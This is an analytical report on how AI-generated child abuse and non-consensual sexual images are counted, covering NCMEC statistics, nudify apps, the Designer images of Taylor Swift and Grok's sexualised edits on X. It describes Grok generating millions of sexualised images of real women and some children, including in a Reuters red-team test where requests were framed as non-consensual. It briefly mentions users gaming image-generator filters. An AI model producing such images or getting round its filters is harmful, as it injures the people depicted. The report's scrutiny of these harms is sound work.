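For six months, much of the press and some politicians mistook Amazon's reports for reports of AI-generated abuse images. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year and called this an explosion of AI-produced abuse material. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them and OpenAI about 75,000. The next day the newspaper added a correction saying that the figure also included attempts to create material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, but this was still wrong about most of the reports. Other outlets repeated the mistake,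 including Engadget under the headline *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet*.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, had reason to doubt the number. For a study published that May, she and her colleagues had interviewed staff at AI companies, other online services and NCMEC, and learned that companies meant different things when they ticked the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form. Under NCMEC's technical instructions, the label means a file is believed to contain AI-generated content, but companies also used it for text requests, known abuse images that users had uploaded and images found in training data.

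Amazon clarified to Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to the version republished in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The company had been scanning AI training data from outside sources, including the public web, before using it. Its software compared each file with the fingerprints of known abuse images and automatically reported matches. In an open letter published the same day, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn pointed out that at least 78 percent of the AI-related reports from early 2025 had therefore involved no AI-generated images.

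NCMEC was in a poor position to correct the story because, it told Pfefferkorn, Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their fingerprints. In its defence, Amazon told Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on. But NCMEC knew that the checkbox was ambiguous and did not mention this in its post about an "alarming increase" in AI-related reports.

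Bloomberg's story also needed correcting. Amazon had said that its scans were deliberately over-inclusive and gave "a high percentage of false positives". When its staff later reviewed the matches, they found that 99.6 percent were not abuse material. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports were confirmed and that it had retracted the rest. Amazon did the review itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate the number of its own mistaken reports.

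The figures for 2024 probably have the same problem. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year, and Amazon says it created that account specifically to report what it found when scanning data for AI projects. If those reports also carried the AI label, they made up almost half of the 67,000 that NCMEC counted for 2024, and about 36,000 came from others. The rise to 400,000 in 2025 would then be elevenfold instead of sixfold. NCMEC has removed Amazon's reports from its 2025 total but has left the 2024 figure at 67,000, so the two years on its page are not comparable.

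Pfefferkorn understated the volume when she concluded that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume". She relied on a remark to Bloomberg by Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". McNulty was probably talking about training data. She added that those reports contained enough detail for police to use, which was not true of most reports from xAI, the company behind Grok. Two months later, NCMEC's breakdown showed about 400,000 AI-related reports from sources other than Amazon. Few of them establish that an image was made, but there were too many to call the volume small.

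The original mistake continued to appear after it was corrected. NBC News' *The AI child exploitation crisis is here* (2026) opens by citing more than a million reports "tied to AI-generated child sexual abuse material" in nine months. In the same article, a senior official at Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that handles many of these cases, says AI-related reports rose by over 600 percent in the first half of 2025, compared with 2023 and 2024 combined. Amazon's reports probably account for most of that increase.

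### What OpenAI and xAI detect

xAI and OpenAI, both developers of closed models, filed more than half of the 400,000 reports that remain after excluding Amazon's, if NCMEC classed all of their reports as AI-related. xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and OpenAI filed 75,027 in the first half of that year.

OpenAI says that several of its reports can concern the same user or file and that it also counts follow-up reports on serious cases. Its 75,027 reports in early 2025 covered 74,559 pieces of content, which could also include repeats. That was 80 times the number of reports in the same months of 2024, according to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026.

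OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company reports every instance of child sexual exploitation it finds, including uploads and requests, and bans the accounts. Some users ask for abuse images or written stories. Others upload existing images and ask for a detailed description, or include them in sexual role-play with the chatbot. OpenAI says its systems are designed to block all of this, so a report may record either a refused request or a successful one. The number of reports is therefore not a count of images that OpenAI's models produced, and the company doesn't publish how many requests got through.

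Such reports are good evidence that many people try to misuse closed services, including ones with strong filters. However, they don't reliably indicate how much abusive imagery those services make, because stronger detection increases reports while reducing the number of finished images. Changes in users' behaviour almost certainly don't explain all of the 80-fold rise in OpenAI's reports in a year, since the number of reports also depends on what its products accept and how much flagged material its staff can review.

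xAI's figures have similar problems, and for most of 2025 its reports contained much less information. The Senate committee's summary of NCMEC's data says that police could not at first act on more than 90 percent of them, because xAI had provided so little about its users. NCMEC met xAI's staff and eventually took the matter to X Corp., after which xAI sent the old reports again with more detail. In a letter to the committee, Fernández (2026), who heads government affairs for xAI in the Americas, said that these concerned 28,255 users. If they included nearly all of the year's reports, each user accounted for almost five on average.

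xAI seems to have filed most of its 2025 reports in the second half of the year. Amazon and OpenAI together filed all but about 30,000 of the AI-related reports in the first half, so xAI can't have filed more than that, provided NCMEC counted its reports as AI-related. xAI filed another 127,000 in 2026 by 22 April, nearly as many as in all of 2025. The controversy over Grok's sexualised images came in January, but xAI had also promised NCMEC that it would report better, and the totals don't show how many reports resulted from each.

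Future reports should be easier to interpret. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) states that NCMEC told the committee in August 2026 that xAI now includes the user's prompt when a report involves image generation. Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them. Amazon's change alone could make the total for 2026 much smaller than the 1.5 million first announced for 2025, even if more people are making abuse images.

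The largest gap is services that file no reports. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to identify companies that do not report despite its requests, and which of them had AI products mentioned in other companies' reports. Such a list would give a first idea of how much activity on small AI sites is missing from the totals.

### Files labelled as AI-generated

NCMEC's staff also examine the pictures and videos attached to reports, which comes closer to a count of actual AI images. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they classed more than 158,000 files as AI-generated. Companies had labelled only about 11,000 that way, although NCMEC added an option to do so to its reporting form in October 2023.

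NCMEC's staff labelled about 14 files for every one that companies labelled. NCMEC treats this as a failure by companies, and many could clearly do better. But a social network that finds a realistic abuse image isn't legally required to work out whether it is synthetic before reporting it, and may have no good way to do so.

NCMEC probably received more AI-generated files than the 158,000 counted. Companies sent it 61.8 million files in 2025, and its analysts labelled 14.6 million that year. McNulty told NBC News that the newest AI images are extremely photorealistic, so analysts presumably mistake some for photographs. Better software could raise the count even if offenders' behaviour did not change. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a classifier to distinguish real abuse images from synthetic ones, which it will give free to vetted organisations, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants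 to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026).

Even a perfect count, though, would not be enough to trace images to models, because NCMEC's label records that AI made a file but not which AI. Someone may have generated the picture on a home computer months before a storage service found it. Without a breakdown of the 158,000 files by model, nobody can tell how many the reporting companies' own models generated.

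### Which tools appear in criminal cases

Court papers are more specific. NBC News found 36 American criminal cases, across 22 states, from the previous three years that involved or mentioned AI-generated child abuse material. More than half were still open, and all of the closed cases had ended in guilty verdicts.

Five of the 36 involved small AI platforms that either had weaker moderation than the large companies or existed to make explicit images. NBC News names a tool in only a few other cases, so the review can't be turned into a ranking. It does show that offenders used quite different kinds of tools:

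- In Wisconsin, federal prosecutors allege that the man whom Instagram reported used Stable Diffusion with add-ons from other users that specialised in producing genitals. They say this allowed him to make photorealistic images of minors. NBC News described the case as ongoing.
- In Idaho, a federal complaint alleges that a registered sex offender generated more than a thousand images on a small image site. Registered users of the site could turn on a mode that removed its filters. That case was also open.
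- In a third federal case, a defendant used a nudify website on photographs of clothed children, including pictures from a school dance and a first day of school. A defence motion to suppress evidence identifies the site. He had also secretly filmed children, and the court sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

Only the Wisconsin court papers identify a model. The papers in the other two cases identify a website, which may have been running an open-weight model on its own servers. Researchers who sorted these cases by how the defendant gained access would count two as online services and one as a private copy. If they sorted by type of model, they would count one as open-weight and two as unknown.

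Prosecuted cases over-represent people who used services that could identify them. A company that runs an online generator may hold a user's email address, payment details, IP address and prompts, and can send these to NCMEC without the user knowing. xAI's reports now include names, phone numbers and session data where the company has them. Somebody who runs a model at home and shares nothing creates no such record. Police usually find that person only through another offence, a tip from someone who knows them or an upload to a company that checks for such material. The Wisconsin defendant used a downloadable model but came to attention through Instagram.

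Once police have seized a computer, the bias can reverse, because a downloaded model usually leaves more evidence on the disk than a visit to a website does. Kolina Koltai, who investigates deepfake sites, told Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that it is often "incredibly difficult" to know which service someone used without the person's devices or browsing history. Using a downloaded model is therefore less likely to lead to an arrest, but if it does, investigators may find it easier to identify the model.

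Pfefferkorn, who has reviewed more than 60 AI-related cases, told NBC News that most people found with AI-generated material also had photographs of real abuse. Prosecutors can build a case on those photographs, so they have even less reason to establish which software made the AI-generated material.

Some cases never reach court because of what the law covers. The district attorney of Ventura County, California, said his office could not prosecute eight cases involving AI-generated material before the state changed its law in 2024, according to ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading*. In the Wisconsin case, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects possessing obscene images at home if they show no actual child. PACT's *Federal appeals court holds that home possession of AI-generated CSAM* explains that the judges felt bound by Supreme Court decisions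 from 1969 and 2002. The ruling did not affect the charges for producing and distributing the images. But where it applies, prosecutors can no longer bring the simplest charge against people who keep wholly synthetic images to themselves, who are also the people with the most to gain from running a model at home.

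## Nudify apps and the models they run on

In the case of the man who used a nudify website on children's school photographs, the court papers name the site but not the model, which the site's customers would not have known either. Researchers have counted 181 websites that make sexual images from uploaded photographs of real people, which together get about 40 million visitors a month. Most of these sites probably run open-weight models, but the main studies don't identify the model behind any site. One lawsuit alleges that an app used Grok, which is a closed model.

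### What the customer sees

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues went through 20 popular sites as a customer would in July 2024. They never uploaded a photograph or paid, so they recorded what the sites advertised, not how well the sites worked. Eighteen offered automatic undressing. Another swapped faces, and the last passed each photograph to a human "expert" who used AI tools and charged $20.

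A typical customer signs in, often with a Google account, uploads one photograph and picks an option. Eight of the 20 sites offered a free nude, but they blurred or watermarked it so that the customer would pay for a clean copy. An image cost 31 cents on average on the cheapest paid plans. Nine sites could also put the person into a sexual scene. Nineteen specialised in women. Half said somewhere on the site that users needed the consent of the person pictured, but none checked.

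Customers never learn which model a nudify app uses because it runs on the operator's side. A browser sends the photograph to a server and gets a finished picture back, and nothing in that exchange has to name the model. In 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis inspected the source code of 85 sites for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and found signs that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that Google provided sign-in for 53. But the company that delivers a web page may not be the one whose machines run the model. Examining the finished pictures would not help much either, because most of each picture still comes from the original photograph.

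### How big the trade is

The best-known early count is *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the analysis company Graphika that covered 34 providers using estimates from a web-traffic service. The newest is *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which searched for sites in March 2026 and took their traffic figures from a similar service. Two sources cover the period in between: the San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024), which opened a lawsuit against several operators, and *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (Mantzarlis, 2025), an article for the news site Indicator.

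| Period | Sites counted | Traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 providers | More than 24 million unique visitors | Lakatos |
| January to June 2024 | The defendants' sites | More than 200 million visits in six months | San Francisco City Attorney |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | More than 10 million visits | Mantzarlis |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Ten most visited of 181 | 161 million visits in three months | ISD |
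| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 sites | 40.1 million unique visitors a month | ISD |

These numbers don't form a trend. Someone who returns to a site five times in a month makes five visits but counts as one unique visitor, and someone who tries three sites probably counts as three unique visitors in the totals.

Between the first count and the last, the number of visitors rose by two-thirds while the number of sites rose fivefold, so part of the increase must come from counting more sites. ISD also included face-swap tools, image editors and clothes changers that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors presumably wanted something harmless. Its ten biggest sites received about 54 million visits a month, while Mantzarlis's ten had received just over 10 million in October. ISD's broader selection probably explains this gap, since a real fivefold rise within a few months is much less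 likely.

The trade has probably grown since 2023, but nobody can say by how much. Visit counts also don't measure how many images the sites made, because many visitors leave without paying and a paying customer can make hundreds.

Revenue is harder to establish than traffic. Lakatos and Mantzarlis estimated the sites' total revenue to be in the millions of dollars, and they believe this is the first such estimate. One site claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions to affiliates, who earn up to 40 percent of the sales they bring in. If that is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. But the site uses the $2.6 million figure to recruit affiliates, and Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a March 2026 Graphika report, could not verify it.

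### What runs behind the page

Between them, ISD and Gibson and colleagues examined about 200 sites, with some overlap. The number for which they identify the model is zero.

ISD states that these tools typically run on Stable Diffusion or Flux, but as general background, not as a finding about its 181 sites. Gibson and colleagues have more direct evidence, because operators of many of the sites they visited described them as built on open-source models. These descriptions may be false, and they are probably a skewed sample, because an operator using a closed model would have good reason to hide it from the model's owner, who could cut off access.

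The San Francisco complaint also blames open-source models that people had adapted to produce pornography, and notes that early versions stay in circulation even after a developer adds safeguards to new ones. But when the city announced the suit, one of its lawyers, Karun Tilak, said it was not entirely clear which programs the sites used. He thought earlier versions of image generators such as Stable Diffusion could probably produce such images, Government Technology reported. His comment about what the models can do is not evidence that any defendant used them.

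Most nudify sites probably run on open-weight models. An operator needs a model that will generate nudity and that no supplier can withdraw. Anyone has been able to download such a model since 2022, and renting a server to run it is easy.

Some sites may not run a model at all. In *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025) found that five of the 20 sites they studied sold access to their own systems through an API, at prices from $20 to $299. They explain that a buyer could use this access to open a new nudify site with its own branding and prices. Two apps with different names may therefore send photographs to the same machines. Many sites also share an owner. ISD looked closely at 28 sites and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to have a common operator. Counting apps thus overstates the number of independent businesses, and probably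 the number of separate models too.

A nudify app that buys access from another nudifier may well still be using a model that was originally released with open weights. If it bought access from a mainstream AI company instead, the images would come from a closed model whose owner could see the requests and refuse them.

The main allegation of this kind concerns Grok. In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI over sexual images and videos a man had made from their photographs. He had not used Grok itself or X, according to WPLN's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The suit alleges that he used an app that had licensed xAI's technology or "otherwise purchased its access to Grok" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), wording that suggests the plaintiffs did not yet know what the arrangement was. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says the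 complaint accuses xAI of producing such material on its own servers for the customers of outside apps. If the allegation is correct, xAI's records should show the app's requests.

The plaintiffs amended the suit in July to add Stability AI, alleging that nudify apps were built on its open-weight models, though the Lieff Cabraser summary names no app. The summary also alleges that Stability AI removed safety restrictions after a more restricted version proved unpopular. If this refers to Stable Diffusion 2.1, that change may have had little to do with nudify apps, because few people built anything on version 2. The release of version 1 is much more likely to have mattered.

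A leaked database could show which models at least one nudify site runs on. The German magazine Der Spiegel found the database, which a well-known nudifier had left exposed, and reported on the people behind the business, its budget and its plans for global marketing. A self-described spokesperson disputed the $3 million budget figure, and the operator took the database offline soon after the magazine got in touch, according to *Nudify app’s plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*.

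### Victims and users in schools

Pupils were among the first to use these tools widely. Mantzarlis writes that in 2023 girls in at least nine countries, from Brazil to South Korea, began to discover that male classmates had turned their photographs into nudes. The San Francisco complaint describes a February 2024 case in which AI-generated nudes of sixteen eighth graders circulated at a California middle school. It also cites news reports of similar cases at schools in New Jersey and Washington state.

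Surveys suggest that such cases are common, but their estimates vary. In a survey by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, 6 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. The same page cites a UNICEF estimate of up to 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes in 11 countries. Lakatos and Mantzarlis report that one in five young people in Spain told Save the Children that it had happened to them before they turned 18. The Spanish respondents could look back on their whole childhood, which may explain part of the gap. All these figures cover deepfakes in general, so some of the images may have come from tools other than nudify apps. The figures also exclude victims who never found out.

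The share of makers who are minors is unknown. School cases show that many are, but images made by pupils are much more likely to be discovered than images that an adult makes of a colleague and keeps private. Most operators could not supply the figure either, because they do not verify age. Of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from the UK, two verified that users were adults, 61 only asked users to click a button to confirm it, and 100 did nothing.

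Adults use these tools too. ISD found men on public forums asking for fake nudes of their sisters, cousins and former partners. One user wanted images of a teacher to endanger her job.

### How people find the apps

ISD found that just over half of the traffic to the ten most visited sites was direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address or used a bookmark. Search engines accounted for 25 percent, links on other websites for 16 percent, social media for 3.6 percent and display advertisements for 2.7 percent.

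These percentages probably understate the importance of advertising. They count visits, so a regular customer who first saw an advertisement months ago counts as a direct visitor every time. They also leave out people who installed a phone app.

Operators evidently think promotion is worth paying for. Mantzarlis reports that Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms in 2025. Eight of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' study had affiliate programmes, and those that published their rates paid affiliates 25 to 50 percent of revenue. Medeiros and colleagues found that 1,543 of 17,386 users on six Reddit forums for sexual AI content mentioned at least one commercial nudify app, and that these users were also likely to share referral codes. Only one of the 3,683 posts that mentioned an app contained the word "consent".

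Some promotion achieves little. Patane traced about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated, that had posted more than 74,000 times to promote a single service. The most active accounts had few or no followers, and hardly anyone reacted to their posts.

App stores made the tools easy to find until recently. In early 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women or put them in minimal clothing, although both companies ban such apps. The group's second investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, found that the stores' search suggestions and advertisements led people to such apps. Thirty-one of the apps were rated suitable for minors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

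By June 2026, ISD's searches no longer turned up the nudify apps it had found in March. That is probably a real improvement for casual users, but it doesn't cover apps with innocent descriptions. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that researchers tested 155 face-swap apps from the two stores and could make intimate fakes with 109 of them.

### San Francisco's lawsuit

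San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of some of the most popular sites in August 2024 under California's law against unfair business practices. The defendants included companies registered in Florida, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia, and several operators the city had not identified.

Briver, a New Mexico company whose two sites had received about 5.5 million visits in six months, was the first to settle. The settlement permanently bars it from running them. By then, ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*. Chiu later put the total at 11, "at least in California", in an interview for Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. A second defendant had settled, and the city expected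 default judgments against at least three more, which courts can issue when a defendant fails to respond.

The qualification about California matters because a site can block visitors from one state and keep operating everywhere else. No one has published traffic figures for the sued sites from before and after the case. Mantzarlis found that visits to ten leading nudifiers rose by 4 percent in the six months to October 2025. One of them received 1.98 million visits that month, more than double its earlier monthly average. The lawsuit may have reduced traffic to particular sites, but it had no visible effect on the trade as a whole.

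One defendant may still be among the market leaders. The complaint lists Itai Tech, a British company with a registered office in Norwich, and a similarly named company in Estonia. In 2026 ISD described one of the busiest sites, which it did not name, as registered in Belize and at a residential address in Norwich, with terms of service under Estonian law. This could be a coincidence, but if it is the same business, it was still operating at least a year and a half after the suit.

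Operators can also replace a lost site quickly. ISD found that many keep several web addresses for the same service and use standard software that lets them set up again elsewhere.

### Responsibility for a paid app's images

When a paid app runs an open-weight model, the model's developer and the app's operator both contribute to the harm, in different ways. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who release capable video models without filtering the training data or adding other safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to abuse. The same reasoning applies to image models. A free model spares the operator the cost of training one, and the developer could have made it less suitable for this use before releasing it.

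The operator's role is more direct. It chose or adapted the model for undressing people, advertised it for that purpose and charged for each image. It receives every photograph and could refuse those of children, or close the service. San Francisco sued only operators, while the Tennessee plaintiffs sued the companies that developed the models.

Without nudify apps, people with technical skills could still run a model at home, but most customers probably would not. The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* describes skilled users gathering on 4chan and less technical ones on Reddit. Simple undressing apps would exist even without open-weight diffusion models, since DeepNude and its copies came earlier. But operators would have found it much harder to offer sexual scenes for a few cents without those models, unless a closed model's owner sold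 them access.

A count of where images came from should list nudify apps under open weights, marked as an inference until someone identifies the models they run on. Some of the harm in that category could still be controlled, because the apps' operators could add filters to their services, though they have a financial reason not to.

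## Grok and Microsoft Designer: sexualised images from closed services

Most nudify sites conceal which model they run, but the evidence is much clearer for two closed services. In January 2024, reporters linked fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift to Designer, a free Microsoft tool. Around New Year 2026, Grok posted an estimated 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days. Nobody outside the companies could download either model, so keeping the weights private does not prevent abuse unless the company also filters requests. Other closed services refused the requests that Grok usually fulfilled.

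### The Taylor Swift images

Explicit AI images of Taylor Swift spread across X in the second half of January 2024. Researchers at a detection company were 90 percent confident that diffusion models had produced them, according to NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E are all diffusion models, so this did little to identify the generator. The company did not try to determine which one was used.

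Reporters learned more by looking at the people who shared the images. On 25 January, 404 Media reported that the images had spread to X from a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes the report as saying that at least one of the group's tools was a free Microsoft image generator. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* identifies the generator as Designer and names the message board 4chan as another source of the images.

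The analysis company Graphika later traced the earliest image to a 4chan thread on 6 January, 11 days before the images were said to have reached Telegram and 12 days before they appeared on X, according to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database. The images therefore probably passed through the Telegram group rather than starting there. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* describes how 4chan users had made a game of getting past the filters on image generators to produce lewd pictures of famous women.

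This is good evidence that people in these groups made sexual images of celebrities with Designer. It is weaker evidence that Designer made any particular picture, because the reporters inferred the source from the tools members were using, and members may also have used others. Microsoft's logs could show which of the viral images came from its servers.

Microsoft said it was investigating and added protections to Designer about a week after the images went viral. 404 Media reported that the change closed the loophole people had been using. Microsoft had built its image generator partly on OpenAI's DALL-E, and OpenAI said its own service declined requests naming public figures, including Swift. Two companies could thus offer closely related models with different filters, and a gap in one company's filter was enough for people to make the images.

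Microsoft could close that gap for all users at once, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. But such a fix works only against known tricks, and people who treat filters as a game will look for new ones.

### One-step editing on X

Grok has its own account on X, and users can publicly send it requests under anyone's post. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced a feature that let users edit any picture on X with one click. Use of the feature rose sharply on 29 December, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). People asked Grok to put women in bikinis or sexual poses, and its account posted the results publicly.

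Someone using a nudify app has to find the app, upload a photograph and usually pay. On X, the photograph, the editing tool and the audience were together. Anyone who saw a finished picture could see how little effort it took and try it on somebody else. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* contrasts Grok with Google's and OpenAI's image tools, which don't publish their results automatically.

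Public posting also made the pictures more harmful to the women in them. A man who uses a private tool may never show anyone the result, but Grok's edits could appear under a woman's own post, in front of her followers. One woman wrote on 5 January, "Immediately delete this." In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that the targets included well-known influencers, musicians and actresses, as well as people who appeared to be ordinary users.

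The new feature probably explains only part of the surge. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted 4.6 million over a period that began two days earlier, so 29 and 30 December added only about 200,000. The timing suggests that Musk's posts did more to spread the trend than the feature's launch did, though a trend can also grow by itself as people copy each other.

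X had a commercial reason to let the image generation continue. On 6 January its head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

X then restricted Grok in two steps. First, it limited image generation on X to paying users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate dates this to 9 January, and Conger and colleagues to 8 January, perhaps because of time zones. On 14 January X added technical blocks on undressing people. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also stop generating images of real people in bikinis, but only where such images were illegal.

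### How many images Grok made

Outsiders could count Grok's images on X because Grok posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Software classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65 percent, as sexualised. At that rate, Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images over the period, or 190 a minute.

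An image counted as sexualised if it realistically showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. Examples include women wearing only transparent tape, and Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini with white fluid on her head. But the definition would also cover an ordinary picture of someone in swimwear at the beach.

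Sampling error hardly affects the total. With 20,000 images, the 65 percent is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either way. Mistakes by the software matter more. The researchers give it an F1 score of 95 percent, which combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the software found. Even with that score, the count could be about a tenth too high or too low, so the true total under the same definition could be anywhere from about 2.7 million to 3.3 million.

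The estimate for children is less certain because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. In random samples, the count of something this rare typically varies by about its square root, which here is 10, so a 95 percent range is about 20 on either side, or 81 to 121 images. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, so the range around the published estimate of roughly 23,000 is very roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

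That range accounts only for random sampling error. Reviewers checked each of these images by hand and counted it only if the person shown was clearly under 18, so the estimate probably leaves out many older teenagers.

Neither 23,000 nor 19,000 is a count of child sexual abuse material in the legal sense. A picture of a child in swimwear could meet the definition of "sexualised" without being illegal, and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, nevertheless writes that Grok produced "at least 23,000" abuse images, although that figure is a midpoint and may include legal images. PoliticsHome did report that the Internet Watch Foundation had found what it called "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok.

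Nobody has measured what share of the 3 million images is NCII. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not look at the prompts or the original pictures and states that it could not assess consent. Some users may have edited photographs of themselves or invented a person, and some originals were perhaps already sexual. The many complaints and public requests leave no doubt that a large number of the edits were non-consensual.

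Two other groups analysed Grok's output separately. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that Grok's output included at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined about 20,000 images from a slightly earlier period.

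| Source | Dates of images examined | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised, realistic images of anyone | 65% |

The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Applying the 65 percent share to the 4.4 million images in the Times' nine days still gives almost 2.9 million. Conger and colleagues counted only women and were deliberately cautious, so their figure is the safer minimum to quote. It is also useful as a check because Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

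The hourly rates are consistent too. The Times' estimate works out at about 8,300 images an hour. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours in early January. The detection company Copyleaks found only about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, but it looked through Grok's public photo tab, which may have shown only a fraction of the images, and its review was too quick to support a total.

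Bouchaud also found that 2 percent of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This is four times the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure for sexualised children, but Bouchaud's figure includes 18-year-olds and non-sexual images. A Google AI model judged the ages, and judging age from an image is difficult even for people.

Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with the number of videos on MrDeepFakes. The comparison shows how much faster Grok was, but the MrDeepFakes videos were pornographic, while many of Grok's public images showed someone in a bikini. Treating the two as equivalent would make Grok look like a far larger source of explicit material than the counts support.

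The counts also leave out all the images that people made privately on Grok's website and in its app. Nobody outside xAI knows how many there were, but they were far more explicit than the ones on X, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

### After the restrictions

The restrictions worked quite well on X itself. Conger and colleagues report that limiting image generation to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January.

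Most of that fall came before the blocks of 14 January could have had much effect. AI Forensics suggests that X had already added some safeguards, but paying users may instead have asked for different things. Either way, xAI and X reduced the public flow of these images within days.

The blocks were narrow, however. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis on X but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users could also still make sexual images on Grok's website and app, so some may have moved there. Public abuse on X therefore fell, but the total number of images people made may not have fallen as much.

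Reuters tested the chatbot directly. Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the person had not consented. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* gives these results:

| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
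|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the images would be used to degrade someone. Grok explicitly called a request inappropriate only seven times. For other failed requests, it gave no response, returned a generic error or produced a picture of a different person.

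Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from changes at xAI or from chance. With so few requests, a gap that wide would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, and Grok did not produce any, so the test measures how Grok handled milder requests.

X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies." X had said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

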